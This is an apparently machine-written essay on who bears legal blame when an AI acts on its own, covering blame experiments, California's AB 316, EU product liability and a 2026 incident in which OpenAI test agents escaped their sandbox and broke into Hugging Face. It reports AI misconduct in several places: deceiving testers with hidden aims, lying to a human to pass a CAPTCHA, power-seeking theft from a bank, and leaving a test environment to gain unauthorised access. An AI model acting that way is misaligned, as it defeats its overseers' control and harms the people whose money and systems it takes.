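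*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California case, had a similar pattern. Ford had developed the Pinto, a small car, in a hurry. Crash tests showed that its fuel tank was dangerous in rear-end collisions, but Ford sold the car without fixing the problem, which would have cost about 15 dollars a car. A Pinto stalled on a motorway, another car hit it from behind, and the fire killed the driver and badly burned a thirteen-year-old passenger. The court upheld 3.5 million dollars in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. Ford's hurry to sell a cheap car did not help its case.

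AI developers have themselves described the danger of racing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and that building AI too fast "is reckless". Unlike Ford's crash tests, a general statement like this doesn't prove that a company knew about a fault in a particular model. But a company that had made such a statement would struggle to claim later that it had never considered the risks of haste.

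But not every warning is an admission of guilt. A company that publicly asks for limits on everyone, including itself, is trying to end the prisoner's dilemma, and it deserves less blame than one that races just as fast while lobbying against any limits. A warning counts most against a company that could have acted on it alone and didn't.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its internal values from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports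 that Anthropic had also paused some model launches.

This makes it harder for a developer to say it has no choice but to race. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for waiting, either. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though share prices move for many reasons. OpenAI had paused training too, after the Hugging Face break-in, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described that pause as forced, according to Axios.

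Anthropic may have found it easier to wait six weeks than most companies would. Karpf (2026) had pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race and making a profit. A struggling competitor might lose much more by waiting. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished training a set of models and already planned to spend the time refining them.

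*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate of the six-week delay's effect. Using its model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

That figure doesn't measure what would happen if a leading company stopped, because Anthropic postponed only one stage of training. The rest of its research continued, which is part of why the effect is so small. A developer could still cite the figure as evidence that one company waiting alone achieves almost nothing, but other kinds of waiting may achieve more. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities for 14 days after training it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting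 period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks such measures are hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 85, when they should stop the car.

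Stopping keeps a driver safe in Häggström's fog, but it may not protect an AI company if another company goes on to build something that endangers everyone. A developer can reasonably say that it can't prevent dangers of that kind alone, and the estimate of 2 to 3 days gives that claim some support. But the invented company's customers were complaining about one model, not about when dangerous AI would arrive, and the company could have kept that model away from their accounts whatever its competitors did.

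## How people assign cause and blame when an AI acts on its own

If the bank's customers sued the invented company in an American court, a jury might have to decide whether the company caused their loss. The judge would explain the law, but largely in ordinary words like "cause" and "foreseeable", and the jurors would bring their own understanding of those words. Lagnado and Gerstenberg argue in *Causation in legal and moral reasoning* that legal ideas of causation are closely related to everyday ones.

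Hart and Honoré claimed that people tend to stop at a free and deliberate act when tracing the cause of a harm, and psychologists can test that claim. Their experiments give some idea of how jurors would react if a developer blamed its AI. They can't show who ought to answer for what an AI does, because most people might be wrong about that.

### Experiments about human beings

Hart and Honoré expected people to say that the stranger with the petrol burned down the forest, but not that a breeze did. McClure, Hilton and Sutton ran four experiments using stories in which voluntary acts and physical causes led to outcomes such as a forest fire (*Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, 2007). Hilton, McClure and Sutton then studied chains of events as they unfolded (*Selecting explanations from causal chains*, 2010). People did prefer voluntary acts as explanations.

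Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, asked people to rate the main events in a sequence that ended badly. In one experiment, people rated intentional acts as more of a cause, and more blameworthy, than accidents or physical events, and they tended to rate later events as more of a cause than earlier ones. People also gave higher ratings to acts with foreseeable results. The findings on intention and timing favour the invented company, which didn't intend the theft and released the model early in the chain, but the finding on foreseeability doesn't, because the company had warning from its own tests.

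The company also shaped the model that stole the money, so it is more than an earlier link in the causal chain. Phillips and Shaw studied a similar relationship between people in *Manipulating morality*, partly because of Pereboom's stories about manipulation. In their first study, 78 Americans read about a government that destroys farm machinery and burns food stores, after which its industrial workers raid a village for food and kill innocent people. In one version the government did this on purpose to provoke the raid, and in the other it was an accident. The workers knew nothing about the government's intentions. People agreed less strongly that the workers were to blame when the government had meant to provoke the raid (an average rating of 4.35, against 5.32 after the accident).

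The government's plan reduced blame for the workers only if it matched what happened quite closely. In another study, the government wanted the workers to attack a particular village. When they attacked a different one, people blamed the workers slightly more (4.27 against 3.89) but blamed the government just as much. Further studies suggested that people blamed the workers less when the plan worked because they thought the government had made the workers attack. How badly people thought the government had behaved did not explain the difference, so they weren't simply moving a fixed amount of blame from one party to the other.

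A misaligned AI resembles the workers who attacked the wrong village, because it does something its developers didn't want. If people think about AI in the same way, they will attribute its misconduct more to the AI itself than if it had carried out its developers' wishes. That might not reduce the developers' blame much, though. The government that caused the food shortage by accident still got almost as much blame (5.05) as the workers who did the killing (5.32).

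Other research is more favorable to developers. Phillips and Shaw describe a 1981 study in which Fincham and Shultz found that people blamed the earlier parties in a chain less if the last person had voluntarily done wrong. Later researchers found that people also blame someone less for getting an intermediary to do something selfish, even if the instigator knew what the intermediary would do.

But people can blame the earlier party less and still blame them heavily. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, gave 90 people in Britain a story in which Adam instructs a hired attacker, Ben, who kills the victim. When people could rate each man freely from 0 to 100, they rated Ben as more of a cause (89.9 against 75.0), but they still gave Adam 83.4 for blame. In a variation, the victim survives with a damaged leg, which later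 causes a fatal fall on the stairs. People then rated both men as somewhat less of a cause, but still highly responsible.

Adam's case is consistent with Hart and Honoré's rule, which doesn't relieve people of responsibility when they work together. A developer and a model that hides its aims are not working together in that way, so the case of the hired attacker is a poor guide to how people would judge them.

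### An AI that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies based on a story much like the invented example. A man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. People in Britain and the United States rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved, and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without Brown, and how likely without the AI. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so people could give both a high score.

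In the first study, 50 people rated the AI as more of a cause than Brown (80.4 against 42.2), more blameworthy (78.4 against 45) and better able to foresee what would happen (67.9 against 38.1). When explaining their ratings, they most often mentioned intention or foresight (26 percent of responses), then the AI's autonomy (20 percent) and its rule-breaking (18 percent).

The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Brown orders the AI to break into the accounts. In another, he makes the same harmless request as before and the AI chooses the means. In the third, he asks for nothing and only tells the AI that he has promising political projects and hopes to find the money for a campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence, hacks the bank, and moves the funds to accounts it controls.

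| Version | Brown as a cause | AI as a cause | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| AI chooses the means | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI also sets its own goal | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People rated the power-seeking AI almost exactly as they rated the one that had only chosen the means. With just over 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points, but a difference of more than about 11 points in the ratings for cause is unlikely. When an AI has robbed a bank, ordinary people may not care much about the distinction that lawyers like Yao would draw between an unauthorised means to a user's goal and a goal the AI has adopted for itself.

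Brown's ratings in the power-seeking version are hard to interpret. He asked for nothing and had little reason to expect a crime, yet people rated his blame at 49.4, about the same as when he had asked the AI to make money. Perhaps some of them chose the middle of the scale because they were unsure. A score of 49 also doesn't mean that they would have made him pay half the losses, or any of them.

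Carro and Lagnado attribute the change in ratings between the first and second versions mainly to the AI's autonomy, but Brown also changes, from a criminal to a man with a vague request. His rating as a cause might have fallen by 31 points simply because he no longer meant any harm.

In the third study, the AI and Brown swapped places. When an AI told Brown to "generate money quickly" and he decided for himself to hack the bank, people rated him 92.7 as a cause and the AI only 27.4. When the AI did the hacking at Brown's request, the ratings had been 79.5 for the AI and 50.9 for Brown. So people may see whoever made the request as less of a cause when a human, rather than an AI, decides how to carry it out, which would fit Hart and Honoré's view.

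However, the swap changed both who made the request and who did the hacking. The AI might have got a low rating because people don't expect much responsibility from an AI that makes a vague suggestion, rather than because a human acted after it. A version in which one man asks another to make money would have helped separate the two explanations.

### When the story includes a developer

The fourth study added the AI's developer. About 80 people read a version in which Brown ordered the hack. The developer's tests had already shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors to market. About as many people read a version in which Brown made his harmless request and went grocery shopping, leaving the AI unsupervised. In that version, the developer had not done adequate security tests, which experts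 said could have anticipated the failure.

| Average rating | Brown (ordered the hack) | AI | Developer (ignored its test results) | Brown (harmless request) | AI | Developer (neglected the tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Blame | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Ability to foresee the outcome | 71.3 | 53.5 | 80.8 | 25.1 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
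| Likelihood of the losses without them | 58.8 | 23.8 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 18.7 | 27.5 |

Even when the AI had chosen by itself to hack the bank, people blamed the developer more than the AI and rated the developer as at least as much of a cause. Carro and Lagnado conclude that ordinary judgement runs against the idea of a responsibility gap. That seems right as a description of what people think, but people who worry about such gaps mostly ask whether blame would be deserved. The developer in this case had also plainly been careless.

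The version with the malicious user is more of a problem for Hart and Honoré. Brown's order to hack the bank was free, deliberate and informed, and he wasn't working with the developer. If people stopped tracing causes at such acts, they should have given the developer a low rating as a cause, but they gave it 77.9. A defender could reply that the developer had a duty to guard against misuse, like the decorator with the unlocked door, or that people who rate every party separately will naturally give several of them high ratings. The second reply has some force, because Hart and Honoré mostly described how people pick out *the* cause, and participants in this study didn't have to pick one.

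Including the developer also changed Brown's ratings. In the version with the harmless request, his rating as a cause fell from 50.9 in the earlier study to 38.1 in this one, and his blame rating fell from 49.7 to 36.4, even though he now had the additional failing of going shopping. The AI's ratings hardly moved. Adding a second human seems to reduce how responsible people hold the first, but not how responsible they hold the AI. In a real case, a user might therefore benefit from blaming the developer, while a developer would gain less from blaming the AI.

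People gave the two developers similar ratings for cause and blame, although they thought the one that ignored its test results was far better able to foresee the harm (80.8 against 61.7). This is surprising, since recklessness is usually worse than carelessness. But the developers appeared in different stories. Brown was a criminal in the story where the developer knew about the danger, which may have made that developer look better by comparison. The study therefore doesn't show that people see no difference between ignoring a warning and never looking for one. To test that, the researchers would have had to keep Brown the same in both stories.

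The study also can't show whether people treat pressure from competitors as an excuse. Only the developer that ignored its results was trying to outpace its rivals, and no participant read about a developer that ignored the same results for another reason.

The study also had no version with a power-seeking AI. In both stories, the AI was working on something Brown had asked for, and it did not deceive its developer. The developer's tests had shown that it could attack banks, as many capable models can, but had not shown any sign of hidden aims. So nobody has yet asked people about a case like the invented company's.

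People rated the power-seeking AI like the one that only chose the means, so one guess is that they would give its developer a rating of around 80 too. A warning about hidden aims could raise that rating, and learning that the AI had fooled its testers could lower it. The invented company's lawyers would probably stress the deception, but no experiment so far shows how well that would work.

### How lawyers might describe the AI

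In their last study, Carro and Lagnado found that people's judgements depend on how a story describes the AI. They split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When Brown had made only his harmless request, people rated the tool at 78.4 as a cause and the language model at 68.7. Brown got 25.0, about half his rating when the story described the AI as a single system, although he had done the same thing. The study didn't include a developer, so it is unclear whether describing the AI's parts separately would also lower a developer's rating.

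A lawyer could also do the opposite and make the AI sound like a person. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether people who see an AI as having a mind blame it more. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT, using scenarios such as an algorithm that gave well-connected people priority for vaccines.

In the first study, 180 people divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. On average, the AI got less than 8 percent, and the programmer and the company together got about 75 percent. People who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

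Joo then tried to change how much of a mind people saw in the AI. In one story, some people read about an unnamed program, while others read about Tay, a tall thirty-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog. In another, the AI was either unnamed or called Tony, a fun-loving guitar player who could make intentional decisions. People assigned 10.2 percent of the responsibility to Tony, compared with 5.8 percent to the unnamed version, and the company's share fell from 29.5 to 23.2 percent. The evidence for both changes is weak because they are statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

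The company also benefited only when the shares of blame had to add up to 100 percent. When people rated each party separately in the story about Tay, the AI got more blame, but the company's blame rating didn't fall and if anything rose slightly. So seeing a mind in the AI may just add another party to the list, which lowers everyone else's percentage without changing what people think of the company. Still, American juries often have to divide fault by percentage, so the effect could matter in court if the AI were on the list.

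Joo's participants hardly blamed the AI, while those in Carro and Lagnado's bank studies often gave it more than 70 out of 100. People may have become more willing to blame AI between 2022 and 2026, but the stories were also very different. Joo's algorithm ranked patients badly, which looks like a product fault, while Carro and Lagnado's AI decided to rob a bank, which looks more like a crime a person would commit.

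Three studies with 628 people in *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) had results consistent with that second explanation. In the studies, a human and a machine acted independently in settings such as driving, medicine and the military. People blamed whichever one had broken a rule, and rule-breaking affected blame equally for the human and the machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other. This differs from what Phillips and Shaw found about manipulation, perhaps because neither the human nor the machine was influencing the other here.

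An AI's involvement can also make people judge the humans more harshly. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 people on lending decisions that went wrong, such as a discriminatory refusal. People placed more responsibility on a human who worked with an AI. A bank employee who had supervised the model in the invented example might therefore be held more responsible than one who had supervised a dishonest colleague.

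### Mock jurors and the AI's share

An American jury can't assign fault to an AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated who gets the blame instead. Each of 199 Americans acted as a juror in two of four cases, which included a data loss and a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

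At first, 36 percent of the jurors blamed the AI itself. If they had thought of it as the deployer's instrument, they should have shifted its share of the blame to the deployer when they learned that the AI couldn't be assigned any. Instead, they often shifted some of it to the victim or the user. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and estimate that it occurred in 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. Even the low estimate would affect many verdicts.

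In some states, a victim who bears half or more of the fault receives nothing, so a small shift in fault can eliminate the victim's payment. Suppose a juror finds that the victim of a $100,000 loss bears 45 percent of the fault, the deployer 45 and the AI 10. If the AI's share goes entirely to the deployer, the victim receives $55,000. If half of it goes to the victim, the victim's share reaches 50 percent and the victim receives nothing. The researchers also explained rules like this one to some of the jurors and showed them how the payments changed as they adjusted the percentages. These jurors rarely moved a party across the threshold, and those who did gave other reasons for it.

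All four cases involved unintentional harm, so they don't show how jurors would assign blame if an AI robbed people on purpose. The customers in the invented example would also be hard to blame, since they had only kept their money in a bank. If one company both developed and deployed the AI and there was no outside user, jurors would have to assign almost all the fault to that company. If a bank had deployed a model trained by another company, jurors could blame either business, and the developer's lawyers would have good reason to argue that the bank should have been monitoring the model.

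## Laws that stop companies from blaming the AI

Some jurors may want to blame the AI itself, but since 1 January 2026 California has barred defendants from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule comes from AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

### Who and what AB 316 covers

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defense that it acted on its own. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* that this includes a business that deploys someone else's model and has little idea how it works. If a bank had deployed the model that stole the 40 million dollars, neither the bank nor the developer could have used this defense.

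The statute defines AI broadly enough to cover a search engine as well as the most advanced models. But it concerns only harm to a plaintiff, so it doesn't affect criminal trials.

Legislators considered AI that escapes human control by deceiving people, as well as chatbots that make mistakes. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on the bill, gives an example of such deception. During testing, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website, and told the worker that it was a person with impaired vision.

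In its analysis, the committee describes AI systems as tools that "are not responsible actors". The statute removes a defence without classifying AI as either a tool or a responsible actor, so it would apply in the same way to a model with free will.

### The Air Canada chatbot

Supporters of the bill cited a small Canadian case. In 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could pay the full fare and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. In fact he had to apply before flying, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

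Air Canada told a tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal remarked that the airline hadn't explained why, and that "in effect" it was treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Air Canada is now well known for having argued this in those words. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes a news report that attributes them to the airline, but the longer extract in the Assembly committee's analysis shows that they are the tribunal's.

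The Air Canada chatbot case is a weak precedent for a misaligned AI. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026), Lee, Ryan and colleagues at the law firm Jones Walker point out that it was a simple dispute about misleading a consumer and that it doesn't bind American courts. The tribunal reasoned that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. That reasoning supports holding a company to what it tells its customers, but a model that secretly empties their accounts isn't telling them anything on the company's behalf.

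The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, so the legislature's ban was mostly preventive.

### The arguments over the bill

The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, didn't want to wait for the courts. It told legislators that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop. In its *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor, it added that an AI has no insurance or bank account, so if its makers could blame it, the people it injured would have no recourse. It compared a company that blames its AI to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame to the dog.

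Two technology industry groups opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress thought it was too early to limit what defendants could argue while people were still debating when plaintiffs should be able to sue. TechNet said the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risked making companies liable for any harm associated with AI. The Assembly committee replied that the bill didn't change the grounds of liability.

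By June 2025, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the bill's aim, but they now feared judges would use it to exclude any evidence about an AI, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or somebody else's fault. The Senate amended the bill in response on 2 September. Under the new subdivision (c), a defendant may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". According to the Institute's letter, the amendments ended the opposition. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records final votes of 38–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly.

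### Whether a company may still call the AI's act unforeseeable

Under these laws, a company can no longer blame the AI, but it might still make the very similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do.

The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for the final vote, supports a broad reading of the ban. It explains the bill in terms of intervening causes, and says that defendants won't be able to cite an AI's conduct as an "independent cause". It also says that AI's autonomy might prompt defendants "to argue it acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". On this reading, a careless company is liable for whatever its AI then does, even if no one could have foreseen it.

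Baker Botts, like Lee and colleagues, reads the statute narrowly, as removing one argument and leaving the rest of negligence law alone. On this reading, a plaintiff still has to show that the harm was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did. The Children's Advocacy Institute made a similar point in writing to the governor, although it wanted the bill to be effective. It said the makers and users of AI and those of any other machine would be "equally responsible or not responsible" for harm.

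The wording favours the narrow reading, since subdivision (c) explicitly mentions foreseeability. The Assembly's remark about foreclosing the argument also predates that subdivision. The privacy committee quoted the remark in May from another committee's earlier analysis, and it still appeared in September, alongside a summary of the amendment that seems to contradict it.

But the narrow reading must still exclude some arguments. The ban would achieve nothing if a company could name its model as the third party in California's jury instruction on superseding causes and present the resulting argument as evidence about foreseeability.

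California's law is probably best read as barring a company from arguing that the model's own act broke the chain of responsibility, while still letting it argue that it took reasonable care or that the harm was outside the risk that made its conduct careless. On that reading, California has rejected the free-act view for civil claims about AI and kept something close to the scope-of-risk view.

The invented company would fare the same under either reading, because its own tests had warned it about hidden aims. The choice of reading would rarely matter to a careful company either, since a plaintiff suing for negligence must prove carelessness under both.

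The choice between the two readings could matter to a company that was careless about something other than the model's aims. Suppose the model had passed a demanding test for hidden aims, and the company's only lapse was failing to check how it handled decimal points. If the model then stole from customers, the narrow reading would let the company argue that the theft had nothing to do with its lapse. The broad reading might not, because that argument amounts to saying that the AI did something the company had no reason to expect.

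The Assembly's own example doesn't settle this. In it, XYZ Corp. releases navigation software without testing it properly in construction zones. A car using the software speeds up at an unmarked road closure and hits a pedestrian. According to the analysis, the pedestrian would win if XYZ's design or testing was flawed, whatever the AI "decided". But this is the kind of accident that the missing tests might have prevented, so the pedestrian should win on either reading.

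Even on the narrow reading, a lot depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Yao accepts that a broad description helps show that a developer had a duty of care, but says it does not solve the harder problem of dividing fault among several parties.

### Blaming other people instead

AB 316 lets the company blame its users, its business customers or the victim. A lawyer might try to argue that the AI is another "entity" whose fault counts. A court would probably reject that argument, because one subdivision would then allow a defense that another forbids.

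The privacy committee wondered whether the owners of a "rogue AI" would instead argue that it had acted outside its duties, as employers sometimes argue about an employee. The statute doesn't mention this argument, but it is hard to distinguish from the claim that the AI acted autonomously.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, some jurors shifted the AI's share of the blame to the victim. If jurors did this in California, the victim would still recover part of the loss, even if they were mostly to blame. California reduces a victim's compensation in proportion to their fault and has no threshold above which they get nothing.

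Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole award from any one of them. This would help if the jury blamed a user who had no money, but the victim still couldn't recover damages for any fault the jury had shifted to them, because the court deducts that share first.

Lee and colleagues advise defendants to show how they limited the AI's authority and what controls they had in place, instead of pointing to its autonomy. Plaintiffs can use the AI's autonomy as evidence. If a company gave a model permission only to answer questions about accounts and the model transferred money out of them, that suggests something was wrong with the safeguards.

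### Other state laws

Other states have approached AI liability differently. A Texas statute that took effect on the same day as AB 316 focuses on intentional misconduct, according to Baker Botts. A developer whose model acted against the developer's wishes would seldom have committed such misconduct.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that is closer to California's. It applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. It divides fault among developers and deployers according to how responsible each was, and it doesn't list the AI as a party that can share the fault.

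Some Californian legislators have also tried to protect companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses a bill that would have given companies immunity from civil claims if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified their AI. By June 2025 the bill offered only a presumption against liability, which a plaintiff could rebut, and it was still in committee. A company with that protection would have had much less need to blame its AI.

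According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, the California legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would need a human to corroborate its output. As of mid-September, the governor had neither signed nor vetoed the bill. The rule would also make it harder for employers to blame the machine, because a person would have taken part in the decision.

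### The European directive on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and an older directive still covers earlier ones.

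Under the directive, software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also covers companies that develop a product for their own use, so it may apply to some models that a developer runs only internally. Ramakrishnan doubted that American product liability would cover such models.

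Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. A company might have supported this defence with Scherer's suggestion that whatever an AI learns after its release is a superseding cause. The directive largely prevents that. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning, and the manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect came from software still within the manufacturer's control. The European Union says in the directive's preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If continued learning substantially changes an AI, it legally counts as a new product from that moment.

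The invented company could be liable even without these rules, because its model already had hidden aims when it was released. It would more likely rely on another exemption, for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This exemption depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the company knew. A developer whose tests missed the hidden aims would therefore not be exempt if better available methods would have exposed them. The relevant period lasts for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that can still update its model has to keep up with new methods of detection. Member states may limit or remove this exemption.

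The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. If a case's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court must then presume the defect or the link unless the company proves otherwise, so the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works internally. The court must also presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence.

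These rules might not help the customers who lost 40 million dollars. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes, but it excludes purely financial losses, which probably include money transferred out of an account. Only human beings can claim under it, so a company whose systems an AI had damaged would need another legal basis.

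The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people who had to prove fault by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims outside the product directive still depend on the law of each member state.

### Whether an AI could be a third party

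Article 13 of the product directive keeps a manufacturer fully liable to the victim when a defect and "an act or omission of a third party" together caused the damage. If a thief exploits a fault in a smart lock and wrecks the house, the lock's manufacturer owes the householder full compensation, although it may be able to recover some of it from the thief. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom they are responsible, can reduce what the manufacturer owes.

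Under the directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce a company's liability, so a company would gain nothing by getting its own AI classed as a third party. It might try, because the directive doesn't define the term, but the AI is more naturally described as the product and its tendency to steal as the defect. If another company's AI had joined in the theft, that AI's maker could also be liable as a manufacturer, and the victim could claim the whole amount from either.

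A company would do better to deny that its product was defective. It could argue that the product was safe and simply chose to do wrong, but people are surely entitled to expect software that doesn't make that choice. Article 13 applies only if the defect was one of the causes of the damage. If a criminal could have entered the house just as easily without the fault in the lock, the manufacturer could still argue that the fault didn't cause the damage.

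### The Law Commission and legal personality

In July 2025, the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, published *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper that made no proposals. The Commission warned of "liability gaps", in which no human or company is liable for what an AI does. The law firm Wiggin reports that the Commission saw difficulties even where there is somebody to sue, because a claimant may struggle to prove causation or show that the defendant had the knowledge that many claims require.

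One option in the paper is to make some AI systems legal persons, which the Commission called "perhaps radical". According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission considered this because it could fill gaps in liability and might encourage innovation by separating developers from liability for their systems. AB 316 exists to prevent that separation. An AI with legal personality could be a defendant, but its developer could also name it as the party that broke the chain of responsibility. The Commission thought current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personality?* (2025).

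*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends having AI agents operate through limited-liability entities called "A-corps". It argues that if nobody could realistically have prevented a harm, making a human pay for it deters nothing and may seem unfair. It adds that existing law would still make the owners liable in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm.

That argument leaves out the decision to release the AI. A developer that can't stop its model from stealing once it is running may still be able to keep the model switched off, and having to pay for thefts gives the developer a reason to do so. Victims also need compensation even if it deters no one, and an A-corp could compensate them only if someone had given it enough money or insurance.

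English law doesn't currently treat an AI as a person, so nobody can sue one. But an AI's act might still break the chain of responsibility, because even a bridge collapse can break it, and a bridge isn't a legal person either. A company in an English court could therefore argue that its model's act was as extraordinary as the collapse of a bridge. In California, the company could make this argument only if it didn't claim that the model acted alone.

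## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in under each view

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The break-in differs from the hypothetical bank theft in several ways, but the public knows a good deal about what the models did and what OpenAI knew beforehand, so the three views can be applied to real facts.

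### What OpenAI's staff knew

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave them a series of exercises called ExploitGym. It switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers, because it is hard to tell how well a model can hack if it refuses to. OpenAI meant the test environment to be sealed off from the internet, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the exercises. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, the models had been told to hack but had not been told to leave the test environment.

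The break-in involved hundreds of agents, which are running copies of AI models that can use tools and act on their own. Much of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The known damage was modest. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the intruder accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, and Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models.

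OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, which gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to the hacking tests and advise that there is no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal system, and take the system offline |
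| 7 July | The hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's main systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were involved |

OpenAI adds that in early July its incident-response leaders did not yet see how significant the agents' behaviour was. It concedes that, with hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

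OpenAI wrote in its report that its staff noticed something wrong and then contacted Hugging Face. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has claimed that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face had already stopped the intruder by itself.

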